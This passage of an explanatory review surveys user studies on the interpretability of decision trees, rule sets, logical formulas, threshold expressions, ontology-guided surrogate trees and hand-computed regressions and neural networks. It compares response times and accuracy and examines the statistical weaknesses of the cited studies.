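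The results for discovering also show that people can underestimate how badly they are doing. Median response times were about 20 seconds for experts and 23 for students, and the two groups rated the questions as similarly difficult. Yet students got more than a third of the answers wrong, about three times the experts' error rate. Measuring only time and ratings would have missed this difference in how well the trees served the two groups.

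Experience may also help explain why size affected accuracy in the earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues but had little clear effect in the tree survey. The business students in that experiment were new to all the formats, whereas almost everyone in the survey worked in or studied computing. The subject may also have contributed, since people who can't follow a tree about animals can often answer from what they already know.

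The participants came from the researchers' own two institutions, and it is unclear how far the results apply to loan officers or doctors. The trees were also small enough for all the text to be readable on a screen, and none had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend". In a tree with 100 leaves, people might have to scroll and search for the right branch, so the number of leaves could matter much more. The only numerical fact in the animal data was the number of legs, so Piltaver and colleagues suggest repeating the work in fields where numbers play a larger part, such as medicine, insurance and bank loans.

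## What makes rule sets and logical formulas hard to apply?

Readers of a rule set have to search for the rule that fits the case, and sometimes have to look up a term that another line defines, whereas readers of a decision tree always know which question comes next. Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to find out which features of a rule set slow people down, which they also described in a conference paper, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). Most of the same researchers had reported a simpler version of this work in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018).

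### Food and medicine for aliens

In the recipe experiments, participants read three facts about an alien and its surroundings, such as that the alien was laughing or that it was the weekend. They also saw rules for what the alien likes to eat. A rule might be "if the alien is laughing, or if it is snowing at the weekend: fruit and grains, or spices".

Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they ticked the food groups that would satisfy the alien. In the verification task, they judged whether a given meal would satisfy it. In the changed input task, they judged whether that answer would change if a different fact replaced one of the three given facts.

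The medicine experiments replaced settings with symptoms and foods with drugs. The researchers invented drug names that start with the same letter as their class, so Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin are all antibiotics. The rules had the same logical structure in both domains, and only the wording and the apparent stakes differed.

Each experiment varied one aspect of the rule sets:

- **Size:** the rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the output part of each rule had 2 or 5 terms. The researchers lengthened the outputs because people could scan the conditions quickly but had to read the outputs in full.
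- **Cognitive chunks:** the rule set contained 1, 3 or 5 chunks, which are groups of conditions treated as one concept. Each chunk either had a name and a line that defined it, or appeared in full wherever a rule used it.
- **Repeated terms:** each of the alien's facts appeared in the rules 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

With two domains, this made six experiments. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each, of whom 52 to 70 passed the practice test. Narayanan and colleagues had used only the verification task. They recruited 100 people for each of their six experiments and analysed data from 452 people in total.

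### What slowed people down

The table shows the average number of seconds each change added to response time. Both studies used response times only from correct answers and subtracted each person's mean time. An asterisk marks effects that survive a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The 2019 study had 66 tests, so a p-value had to be below about 0.0008.

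| Change | Medicines, 2019 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2* | 1.0 | 3.3* | 3.8* |
| One more output term | 2.4* | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One more chunk | 6.0* | 5.9* | 4.6* | 8.4* |
| Naming the chunks | 13.0* | 7.9* | 11.8* | 15.3* |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.4* |

In the 2019 paper's table of results, the effects of lines and output terms survived the correction only for medicines, but in its text they survived only for recipes. The two domains are swapped between the text and the table in several other places too, so either the text or the table probably has the labels reversed. This matters little because the effects are similar in both domains.

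Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts, or chunks, matter most, followed by size and then repetition. However, the comparison makes chunks look a little worse than they are, because the researchers wrote the rule sets so that people needed every chunk to reach the answer but could skip many of the extra lines after a glance. Each extra chunk therefore added a step to the reasoning, while an extra line mostly added text to scan. Similarly, the tree survey by Piltaver and colleagues found that a longer path slowed people down more than extra leaves elsewhere in the tree.

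It is unclear why an extra line added about three times as much response time in 2018 as in 2019. In the 2019 size experiment, each fact about the alien appeared three times regardless of the rule set's length, which may have made the extra lines easier to skip.

Repetition probably has a small effect that the 2019 study could not detect. The study's estimates of 0.9 and 1.9 seconds are not far below those from 2018, one of which remained statistically significant after the correction. The 2019 results imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1.5 to 3.2 seconds for recipes and −1.3 to 5.1 seconds for medicines, which are consistent with both no effect and an effect of 2 seconds. This matters for algorithms that learn rule sets, because some penalise overlap between rules, which is much the same as penalising repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers pay more attention to length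 and to how a model introduces new concepts.

### Why did named chunks take longer?

The researchers expected names to save time, because a reader could then remember one concept instead of several conditions. The rule set for tree B shows the two options. With the chunk written out, it reads:

- Grant if income is above €30,000.
- Grant if someone guarantees the loan and the applicant has missed no payment.

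With a named chunk, it reads:

- An applicant has a *sound guarantee* if someone guarantees the loan and the applicant has missed no payment.
- Grant if income is above €30,000.
- Grant if the applicant has a sound guarantee.

In both studies and both domains, people were slower with the named version, by 8 to 15 seconds.

The named version is longer, which explains part of the difference. The rule sets had three chunks on average, so naming them added three lines. At the 2018 study's time per line, three lines take 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the slowdown in that study. At the 2019 study's time per line, they take only 3 to 3.5 seconds of a slowdown of 8 to 13 seconds. Naming also shortens the rules that use the chunks, which should have saved some time.

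Another likely reason is that names make people search twice. A reader who looks for "guarantor" in the named version finds it in the definition, works out whether the applicant has a sound guarantee, and then has to look for the rule that uses this term. In the version without the name, the reader only has to find and read one long line. Both papers suggest highlighting the relevant terms in future experiments. If the slowdown then disappeared, searching would be the likely cause.

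The names also had unfamiliar meanings. In one example from 2018, "windy" meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. Nobody already knows this concept, and the ordinary meaning of the word probably interferes, so the name is one more thing to remember. Loan officers who already talk about sound guarantees might well be faster with the named version. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on logic programs in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

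Finally, participants had little chance to benefit from the names. In the 2019 experiment, each named chunk appeared only twice in the rules, and every question was about a new alien with new preferences. Someone who applies the same rules to fifty applicants has to learn the definition only once. Lage and colleagues recommend testing whether the result changes when the concept is familiar or when the rules use it more often. Until someone runs those tests, their finding is good evidence against inventing names for readers who will use a rule set once, but it is weak evidence about staff who use the same rules every day.

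### Slower answers without more errors

In 2019, none of these variations had an effect on accuracy that remained significant after the correction. The clearest sign of an effect was for longer outputs. Going from two output terms to five would lower an accuracy of 90% to about 86% in both domains, with uncorrected p-values of 0.011 and 0.077. This evidence is too weak to establish an effect, but the agreement between the domains makes it hard to rule one out.

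In the 2018 study, two effects on accuracy remained significant, both in the tasks about medicines. Extra lines made people less accurate, while extra chunks made them more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues note that complex material can cause errors but can also make people think more slowly and carefully.

Lage and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear effect in 2019 to having told participants to put accuracy first. Their strict practice test probably contributed too.

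Under these conditions, people needed about 24 seconds longer to use a rule set with five chunks than one with a single chunk, but a study that recorded only accuracy would have concluded that the two were equally easy to use. Finding no difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about difficulty unless the study also reports response times, or limits them so that people who need longer make more errors.

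Accuracy can still differ greatly, even when people take care. In the size experiments, the odds of a correct answer on the changed-input task were between a fifth and a quarter of the odds on the simulation task.

Participants also reported difficulty that their accuracy didn't show. On a five-point scale, they rated the rules 0.05 points harder to use for each extra line, 0.12 for each extra output term and about 0.2 for each extra chunk. All of these effects remained significant after the correction. But participants earned a flat $3, so taking longer lowered their hourly pay, and Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the ratings followed response times.

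### The same formula in different forms

Any logical formula can be rewritten without changing its meaning. Computer scientists call this knowledge compilation when they do it to make a formula easier for a computer to work with. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested whether a formula's form also matters when people use it.

Tree A, for example, can take either of these forms:

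| Form | Grant the loan if |
|---|---|
| Disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "ands" | (high income and clean record) or (low income and guarantor) |
| Conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of "ors" | (low income or clean record) and (high income or guarantor) |

The forms give the same decision for every applicant. For a high earner, the second bracket of the CNF is always true, so the decision depends on the payment record. For a low earner, the first bracket is always true, so the decision depends on the guarantor.

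Many researchers assume that DNF is the easiest form to read, and Booth and colleagues expected to confirm this. They recruited 25 people at MIT, who each answered 60 questions in about an hour. The questions were about artificial agents that drove on a highway, sorted casualties in an emergency, or played chopsticks, a hand game about adding up fingers. Participants saw a situation and a formula for when the agent takes a certain action, and judged whether the agent would take that action in that situation. The formulas appeared as indented lists with phrases such as "all of" and "one or more of". Some agents behaved badly, for example by merging left when there was a car on the left, so participants could not rely on common sense.

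On average, people answered 92.6% of the questions correctly, took 32.5 seconds and rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5. The features that distinguish DNF and CNF had no significant effect on accuracy, time or confidence, with p-values between 0.42 and 0.84. This fits the pilot studies by Lage and colleagues, which found no significant difference between the effects of "and" and "or".

Formula size affected response time and confidence (p < 0.001 for both) but not accuracy (p = 0.95). Lage and colleagues found the same pattern with different participants and much simpler conditions.

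The form of a formula can still matter because it affects the formula's length. The formula "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)" has six conditions, but its CNF has eight brackets of three conditions each, or 24 conditions. Booth and colleagues dropped two of the forms they planned to test because pilot participants were unwilling to work through such long formulas. Their results therefore suggest that people can handle many forms as long as the formula is reasonably short.

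### "None of"

The study also covered formulas that negate a whole group of conditions. These two statements are equivalent:

- Grant if the applicant has a high income and *none of* these: a missed payment, another loan.
- Grant if the applicant has a high income, has *no* missed payment and has *no* other loan.

The formulas A ∧ ¬(B ∨ C) and A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C are logically equivalent, and the first contains a "none of", ¬(B ∨ C). Booth and colleagues expected people to manage "none of" easily, because English has the word "nor", and to struggle with "not all of", which has no single English word. In interviews after the test, 23 of the 25 participants said that "none of" was particularly challenging, and only one mentioned "not both of". The interviewers at first listed "none of" among the examples in their question, but participants continued to name it after they stopped doing so. Ten participants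 also complained about double negatives.

The evidence from performance is weaker. Negated groups had a barely significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.046) and no significant effect on response time. Booth and colleagues tested six properties of form on three measures, and three of the 18 tests were significant. About one would be expected by chance, and none would survive a Bonferroni correction. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), who study a family of logics for describing concepts, write that it is difficult to draw quantitative conclusions from user studies, whatever their scale, participants or notation. Still, Piltaver and colleagues found that negation clearly affected time and errors when people checked statements about trees, so the participants' complaints are probably justified.

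The subject of the questions significantly affected all three measures (p < 0.001). People reported the highest workload for chopsticks, averaging 40 on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale, compared with 35 for the emergency and 34 for driving. They had to add numbers and keep track of left and right in the chopsticks questions, while the emergency questions involved checking conditions such as whether a pulse was outside the range 40 to 70.

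Lage and colleagues, by contrast, found much the same trends for recipes and medicines. Their two domains differed mainly in vocabulary, and in both, people checked a condition by matching words. A change of domain seems to matter more when it changes the work needed to check each condition.

### Points instead of combinations

Some decisions depend on whether enough conditions are true, which is awkward to express with "and" and "or". A threshold expression, also called a tooth expression after its symbol, gives each condition a weight and compares the total with a threshold. In the notation that Kutz, in *The Perceptron and the Tooth*, uses,

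∇∇ₜ(w₁ : C₁, …, wₘ : Cₘ) is true if the weights of the true conditions add up to at least t

The points version of tree B, with its threshold of 2, is an example. Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues give a real one in *Two Knowledge-driven Approaches to Explaining Black-box Models*. In Florida, a score sheet assigns points to aspects of a crime, and prison is compulsory above 44 points.

For tree B, the DNF "high income, or a guarantor and a clean record" is just as short. The difference grows with the number of conditions. To express "at least three of these six", a DNF needs 20 groups of three conditions, or 60 conditions, while a threshold expression lists each condition once.

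*Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators* (Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri, 2022) reports a user study comparing threshold expressions with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). According to a shorter account, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Tooth Expressions* (2022), respondents did two classification tasks with concepts written either as threshold expressions or as one of several types of DNF. The researchers measured accuracy, response time, confidence and how understandable people found each format.

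People were generally faster with threshold expressions than with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), as the researchers had predicted. This may be partly because an equivalent DNF can be much longer. People less familiar with logic also found threshold expressions more understandable. The results depended on the task, the type of DNF and the respondent's background, so they do not show that threshold expressions are better for everyone. Kutz later described the study as "some evidence" that threshold expressions are easier for people without training in formal logic.

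Threshold expressions may also make it easier to answer questions about changed inputs. Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues argue that these expressions show clearly which factors count for or against an output, and by how much. If an applicant with 2 points loses the guarantor, the reader only has to subtract 1. With a long DNF, the reader may have to recheck several groups of conditions.

### What a symbol count captures

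*Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (2023) defines a formula's complexity as its number of literals and operators, and minimises this number to make formulas more interpretable. A literal is a condition or its negation, and the operators include "at least k of these", which the designers modelled on medical checklists. The rule "at least three of these six" has a complexity of 7, from six literals and one operator. Rewritten in disjunctive normal form (DNF), as an "or" of "ands", the same rule has a complexity of 81, from 60 literals, 20 "ands" and one "or".

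Counts of this kind match what the experiments found about size. They rise with each line, output term and chunk, all of which slowed people down, and they give both forms of tree A in the table above a complexity of 7. They are also lower for threshold expressions than for long DNFs, as the response times were.

For negation, which version counts as simpler depends on the counting rule. Under the 2023 paper's rule, the version with "none of" has a complexity of 5 and the other version 4, because a negated condition counts as a single literal. Counting every letter, "and", "or" and "not" in the symbolic formulas gives 6 for A ∧ ¬(B ∨ C) and 7 for A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C. An algorithm that minimised this second count would choose the "none of" wording, which almost all of Booth and colleagues' participants complained about.

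Naming a chunk of conditions can also lower the count of items in a rule set while slowing people down. Suppose that two rules share a chunk of four conditions. Writing the chunk out in both rules takes eight conditions. Naming it takes seven items: the four conditions in the definition, the name itself and its two uses. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, the rules also used each named chunk twice, and people were slower with the names.

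Counting the whole formula also ignores how much of it a reader needs for a particular case. A reader can answer yes to a DNF after finding one true group of conditions, but has to rule out every group to answer no. Many of Booth and colleagues' participants said that DNF let them stop early. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) partly accounts for this by considering whether each decision has a small explanation, which for a positive decision can be a single group. This still measures size, and gives "the pulse is not between 40 and 70" the same weight as "the car is on the left".

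A symbol count, like a count of leaves, doesn't measure layout. In their pilot studies, Lage and colleagues tried rules and paragraphs, different text colours, and both "if A, then B" and "B if A". These choices affected response time and accuracy, and the researchers kept the combination that gave the highest accuracy and satisfaction.

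## Does it matter which concepts a tree uses?

If the bank rewords a question in tree A from "does someone guarantee the loan?" to "is there third-party surety for the exposure?", the tree's syntactic complexity scores stay the same, but most applicants would find it harder to use. Learning algorithms also choose between concepts, because different facts about applicants often separate the same outputs almost equally well. An algorithm that chose the facts people find easier could make a tree more understandable without making it smaller.

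Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tested this idea with Trepan Reloaded, an algorithm that favors general concepts, such as gender, over specific ones, such as being self-employed.

### How Trepan questions a neural network

Trepan Reloaded is a modified version of Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s. Trepan builds a surrogate tree for a neural network, or for any other model that gives an output for each case:

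1. It labels the training cases with the network's outputs instead of the true outcomes, so the tree imitates the network, mistakes included.
2. At each node, it makes up more cases that satisfy the conditions on the path so far, and gets the network's outputs for them. Ordinary tree learners have fewer cases to work with as the tree gets deeper, but Trepan can always generate more.
3. It picks the question that best separates the outputs.
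4. It moves on to the unfinished node with the most room for improvement.
5. It stops when nearly all the cases at each remaining node have the same output, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

Step 3 generally uses information gain, the amount by which a question reduces entropy. Entropy measures how mixed the outputs are. With two possible outputs, entropy is 1 if the cases are evenly split between them and 0 if all the cases have the same output. Suppose the network grants half of 100 loans, and a question divides the applicants into two groups of 50, with 80% granted in one and 20% in the other. Entropy falls from 1 to 0.72, so the information gain is 0.28.

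### Preferring general concepts

An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. In the paper's small loan example, "Male" and "Female" fall under "Gender", "Gender" falls under "Quality", and everything falls under "Entity". Trepan Reloaded uses the ontology to calculate the information content (IC) of each concept:

IC = 1 − log(number of subconcepts) / log(total number of concepts)

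The subconcepts of a concept include the concept itself and an empty concept that covers nothing. General concepts have many subconcepts and therefore a low IC. The algorithm then replaces the information gain of each question with

modified gain = (1 − IC) × information gain

The example has 13 concepts in total.

| Concept | Subconcepts | IC | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 12 | 0.03 | 97% |
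| Gender | 4 | 0.46 | 54% |
| LoanApplicant | 2 | 0.73 | 27% |

The paper prints 0.04 for Entity, but 1 − log 12 / log 13 is 0.031.

This can change which question the algorithm picks. Suppose the question with a gain of 0.28 is about a concept as specific as LoanApplicant, and a question about gender separates the outputs slightly less well, with 75% granted in one group and 25% in the other. The gender question has a gain of 0.19, so Trepan would choose the specific question. The adjustment lowers the gains to 0.08 for the specific question and 0.10 for the gender question, so Trepan Reloaded would choose the gender question.

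If a feature is missing from the ontology, Trepan Reloaded sets that feature's information gain to zero and never uses it in a tree. The loan ontology in the study had no concepts for credit history or education, so the trees could not use either.

The IC also depends on how finely the ontology's designer divides each concept. If the designer adds "SelfEmployed" to the example without dividing it further, its IC is 0.74. Adding ten kinds of self-employment under it lowers its IC to 0.22, although readers are no more familiar with the term.

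### A test with 63 people

Confalonieri's team recruited 63 volunteers from among students, friends and acquaintances. Of these, 28 had a doctorate and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. Thirty-four used trees about loans and 29 used trees about heart disease. In each domain, the researchers trained a neural network and extracted six trees from it, a small, a medium and a large one with each of two algorithms. Small trees had up to 10 questions, medium ones 11 to 20 and large ones 21 to 30. Participants did not know which algorithm had produced a tree.

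After a short video about decision trees, they did four tasks:

- **Classification:** work out the tree's output for a person described in a table.
- **Inspection:** judge a statement about the tree, such as whether education affects the decision for men.
- **Comparison:** look at a Trepan tree and a Trepan Reloaded tree from the same size class, and rate which is easier to understand.
- **Empowerment:** say in their own words what, if anything, a refused applicant could do to get the loan.

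Confalonieri and colleagues reported the first two tasks in their 2020 conference paper and added the other two in the 2021 journal version. The table gives the averages from the 2021 paper, with confidence and ease rated from 1 to 5.

| Task and algorithm | Accuracy | Response time | Confidence | Rated ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, Trepan | 87% | 43.3 s | 4.38 | 4.06 |
| Classification, Trepan Reloaded | 94% | 24.3 s | 4.56 | 4.50 |
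| Inspection, Trepan | 78% | 28.4 s | 4.10 | 3.83 |
| Inspection, Trepan Reloaded | 90% | 21.3 s | 4.36 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment, Trepan | 49% | 117.5 s | – | – |
| Empowerment, Trepan Reloaded | 67% | 57.8 s | – | – |

People did better with Trepan Reloaded on every measure, and made about half as many errors in the first two tasks. A few very slow answers seem to have raised the average classification time for Trepan, where the standard deviation was 65 seconds, compared with 16 for Trepan Reloaded. The typical saving was therefore probably smaller than 19 seconds. The conference paper gives longer inspection times for the same participants, 35.9 seconds with Trepan and 26.6 with Trepan Reloaded, but the saving is about a quarter in both versions.

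Inspection took less time than classification, even though the researchers expected it to require a closer look at the tree. Practice may explain this, since participants had already classified cases with the same six trees.

In the comparison task, people generally rated the Trepan Reloaded trees as easier. The preference was clear for small and medium trees, but for large ones it was significant only in the loan domain. In 60% to 84% of cases, depending on the domain and tree size, these ratings agreed with the ones people had given after using the trees.

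The researchers also compared the free-text answers in the empowerment task with the correct answers. They used software to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers based on its words, and calculated how similar the vectors were. Answers about Trepan Reloaded trees were closer to the correct ones. This is weaker evidence than the share of correct answers, because "increase your income" and "reduce your income" have very similar vectors. The improvement in accuracy was significant only for loans. Each person did this task with just one tree from each algorithm, so the result depends heavily on those trees.

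### How much fidelity did the trees lose?

Excluding some questions and penalising others could make a tree imitate the network less closely. Average fidelity fell from 92.7% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.2% to 88.2% for heart disease. Both papers put the drop at around one percent in each domain, which is right for heart disease but too high for loans. The trees also became less accurate at predicting the true outcomes, by 1.6 percentage points in one domain and 3.2 in the other, but the two papers differ on which domain had the larger drop.

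For a person using the tree, the gain in participant accuracy outweighs the loss in fidelity. Suppose that people classify heart cases with the overall accuracies of 87% for Trepan and 94% for Trepan Reloaded, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the tree's. With two possible outputs, a person's answer matches the network's when the person reads the tree correctly and the tree agrees with the network, or when the person misreads the tree and the tree disagrees with the network. This happens in 0.87 × 0.892 + 0.13 × 0.108 = 79% of cases with Trepan, and in 84% with Trepan Reloaded.

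Fidelity compares only outputs, so a tree can score well while misrepresenting which facts the network uses. One of the small loan trees produced by Trepan Reloaded splits on gender first. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that extracted trees could help people find discrimination in a model. But Trepan Reloaded favours gender because of its place in the ontology, so the network may depend on it less than the tree suggests. The tree also can't show whether the network relies on credit history.

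### Was it the concepts or the size?

The researchers matched the trees in each pair only by size class, so their sizes differed. A tree with 4 questions and one with 10 would both count as small. The Trepan Reloaded trees also had slightly lower values of U, the score that combines leaves and branches.

| Domain | U for Trepan | U for Trepan Reloaded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 3.56 | 3.46 | −3% |
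| Loans | 2.89 | 2.63 | −9% |

These differences look too small to explain the results. If response time were proportional to U, a 9% reduction would shorten the 43-second classification time by about 4 seconds, but the actual difference was 19 seconds.

The researchers' statistical models started with U, the algorithm, the task, the domain and all their interactions, plus a term for each participant. They then removed terms that did not improve the prediction. Higher values of U were associated with more errors (p = 0.0005), longer response times and lower ratings of ease (both p < 0.0001). After controlling for U, participants were still more accurate with trees from Trepan Reloaded (p = 0.0002), responded faster and gave higher ratings of ease (both p < 0.0001). U and the algorithm did not interact, so the advantage of Trepan Reloaded was about the same for simple and complex trees.

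U also seemed to slow people down more on inspection than on classification, which makes sense because inspection covers more of the tree. The evidence for this is weaker than reported, because the papers give p = 0.0044 but the test statistic printed next to it corresponds to about 0.044. Several other p-values in the journal version are also about ten times too small for their statistics.

Including U in the model does not control for every difference in form, because U describes the whole tree. Piltaver and colleagues found that the path to the answer affected response time more than the number of leaves did, so part of the advantage could come from shorter paths to the answers.

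The facts missing from the loan ontology may also have helped readers of the Trepan Reloaded trees. One of the published inspection statements was about education, which the ontology leaves out. Readers of a Trepan Reloaded tree could reject such a statement after finding no question about education, while readers of a Trepan tree might have had to work out whether education mattered for a particular group.

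The biggest weakness is the small number of trees. The comparison of the two algorithms uses about 750 answers, but these come from only 12 trees, in six pairs, and the statistical models have no term for the individual tree. Even if the Trepan Reloaded tree had done better in all six pairs, a sign test on the pairs would give p = 0.03, which is much weaker evidence than the published values.

The study is therefore good evidence that these particular Trepan Reloaded trees were easier to use, and that U leaves out something important about them. It is only moderate evidence that the concepts were the reason. In *Understandability of Global Post-hoc Explanations of Black-box Models*, Confalonieri (2020) published the participants' answers, data about the trees and the analysis scripts, so other researchers could add a term to the analysis for each tree and perhaps for the length of each path.

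### General or only familiar?

Even if the concepts made the difference, their generality may not be the reason. Confalonieri's team expected general concepts to help because people are more familiar with them, but the study did not measure familiarity. For example, "gender" is more general than "self-employed", but it may also be easier to understand because it is an everyday word with two obvious values in the data.

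The researchers support their assumption with a 1976 study of categories by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues. But that study is best known for finding that people identify objects fastest at a middle level of generality. For example, they identify an object as a chair faster than as furniture or as a kitchen chair. If the same is true of the questions in a tree, an algorithm that always favours the more general concept will sometimes choose one that is too general.

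Very general questions can also be hard to answer. *SemTree* (2026) describes trees made of plain-language questions, including one for deciding whether any of a large set of written rules applies to a person. One of its questions is whether the person's situation confirms a condition that the rule requires. This question fits every rule, but the reader has to work out what the rule requires and then compare that with the facts. "Is the applicant self-employed?" is more specific and probably easier.

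Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing a specific but familiar concept, such as "has missed a payment", with a general but unfamiliar one, such as "has an encumbrance". The distinction matters most for expert users. A cardiologist may find a technical term for a heart test as easy as "gender", so penalising specific concepts could remove useful questions without making the tree easier to use.

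### Familiar names in logic programs

An experiment with logic programs gives cleaner evidence about familiarity because it changed the names but not the structure. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Muggleton and colleagues later reported the same experiment with a second one.

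Each student worked with four programs, each of which defined one family relation (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor) under the neutral label p. Some students saw the names "father" and "mother" in the rules and ordinary first names in the family tree. Others saw q1 and q2 instead of "father" and "mother", and two-letter codes instead of first names. The students answered seven questions per program, such as whether p holds between two given people.

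Average scores were higher with the familiar names for all four programs. The difference was significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03), and the evidence was weaker for great-grandparent (p = 0.07). In a pilot study, 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic did not benefit from familiar names, but 13 of them got everything right, so there was little room for improvement.

The researchers also tested whether an intermediate concept helps. A learning algorithm can invent such a concept to shorten a program, which is called predicate invention. Here the invented concept was "parent", which the programs always called p1. With p1, the definition of great-grandparent needs three rules instead of eight. The table gives symbol counts, based on Muggleton and colleagues' definition of textual complexity, and average scores out of 7.

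| Program | Symbols without p1 | Symbols with p1 | Score, all students | Score, students who named p correctly | Score, students who named p incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Using p1 did not help in general. The clearest sign of a benefit was for great-grandparent, where p1 cuts the number of symbols by three quarters, but it appeared only among students who had the codes and answered the questions before naming the program (p = 0.09). The experiment doesn't show whether a *meaningful* name for p1 would help, because nobody saw it under the name "parent". Readers had to look up what p1 meant, much as people had to look up the named chunks that slowed them down in the experiments by Lage and colleagues.

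The ancestor program was the hardest even though it was fairly short, probably because it is recursive, meaning that its definition of p refers to p itself. Everyone also did it last, so tiredness may have made it harder, while practice may have helped with great-grandparent.

Students who recognised a relation and named it correctly scored 1 to 2.7 points higher than those who gave a wrong name (p < 0.001 for each program), and they also answered faster. Recognising a concept may make a program easier to apply, but Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that students may instead find a program easier to name because they can work through it. Asking students to name the relation before they answered the questions did not generally improve their scores, which supports the second explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the naming task also captures how a program relates to what people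 already know, which is different from being able to apply it.

In the second experiment, 43 other students worked with invented chemistry that had the same structure as the grandparent program. The researchers first asked 22 of them to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen tried, and only one succeeded. The other 21 students in this group averaged 1.8 out of 7 on the questions before seeing rules that a learning program had produced, and 5.2 afterwards. Students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.3. Guessing every answer would earn about 3 points. People can therefore apply a concept that is new to them if the rules spell it out, though many still found it difficult.

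## How well can people work out the outputs of regressions, neural networks and agents?

People who apply a tree or a rule set mostly check conditions, but applying a regression requires arithmetic. A logistic regression is a linear model that adds a constant to its weighted sum and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If that number is at least 0.5, the output is yes. A small neural network computes several such weighted sums in layers, and the results of one layer are the inputs to the next.

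### Trees, regressions and networks by hand

Slack and colleagues tested decision trees, regressions and neural networks on people with at least a high-school education, 930 of whom remained after the attention checks. Participants saw each tree as an ordinary diagram. For the regression, they received a worksheet with a blank for every product and total, and a tip to type the last formula into a search engine. For the neural network, they received similar worksheets, with one page per layer. For the "what if" question about a slightly different input, people could see the numbers they had already entered but had no blanks for redoing the calculation.

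| Model | Original input | "What if" question | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did significantly better with trees than with the regression or the network on both questions. The regression and the network differed significantly only on the "what if" question, where accuracy with the network was indistinguishable from guessing. This is unsurprising, because changing one input to a regression changes the total by that input's weight times the size of the change, so a reader who has the old total can update it quickly. In a network, the same change can alter every sum in the first layer and then every later one.

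People did better with the trees than with the regressions, even though the data probably favoured the regressions. Slack and colleagues rotated three of their four artificial datasets, which tends to make the boundary between yes and no diagonal. A regression can express a diagonal boundary with one weighted sum, but a tree has to approximate it with a staircase of cut-offs. An example tree in the paper has only two inputs, yet one of its paths is ten questions long.

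### Counting the steps for one input

To compare such different models, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. For a tree, each question on the path takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and choosing a branch. Reaching the leaf adds two more. An input that ends at depth d therefore takes

operations = 3d + 2

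This gives 17 operations at depth 5 and 32 at depth 10. Tree A takes 8 operations for every applicant, while tree B takes 5, 8 or 11, depending on the applicant. Both trees have four leaves, a measure of size that doesn't depend on the applicant.

For a regression, suppose the bank turns the points version of tree B into a logistic regression. The weights are 2 for a high income, 1 for a guarantor and 1 for a clean payment record, and the constant is −1.5. The applicant with a low income, no guarantor and a clean record then requires these steps:

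| Step on the worksheet | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each fact by its weight | 2 × 0, 1 × 0, 1 × 1 | 3 |
| Add the products | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Add the constant | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 |
| Convert to a number between 0 and 1 | 1 / (1 + 2.7^0.5) = 0.38 | 4 |
| Compare with 0.5 | Below 0.5, so refuse | 1 |

The calculation takes 11 operations for every applicant, because a regression uses all its weights each time. A count taken from computer code, as in the study, may differ slightly. Four of the 11 are unnecessary, because the converted number is at least 0.5 exactly when the total before conversion is at least 0. A reader could therefore stop at −0.5 and refuse the loan. The worksheet didn't mention this shortcut, so some people may have made mistakes in a step they didn't need.

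Operation counts are more informative when they compare inputs to the same type of model than when they compare different types. A count 11/8 as high doesn't necessarily mean that the regression is 11/8 times as hard as tree A, because only two of tree A's eight operations involve a decision. The others are three lookups and three checks for a leaf, which a person does at a glance.

### More operations took longer

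Response time rose with the number of operations, most clearly when people worked out the original output. People took much longer on the neural networks than on the other models, sometimes over half an hour, and Slack and colleagues suspect that they persisted only because they feared losing their pay. The researchers had planned a dataset with ten inputs but dropped it when pilot participants took too long.

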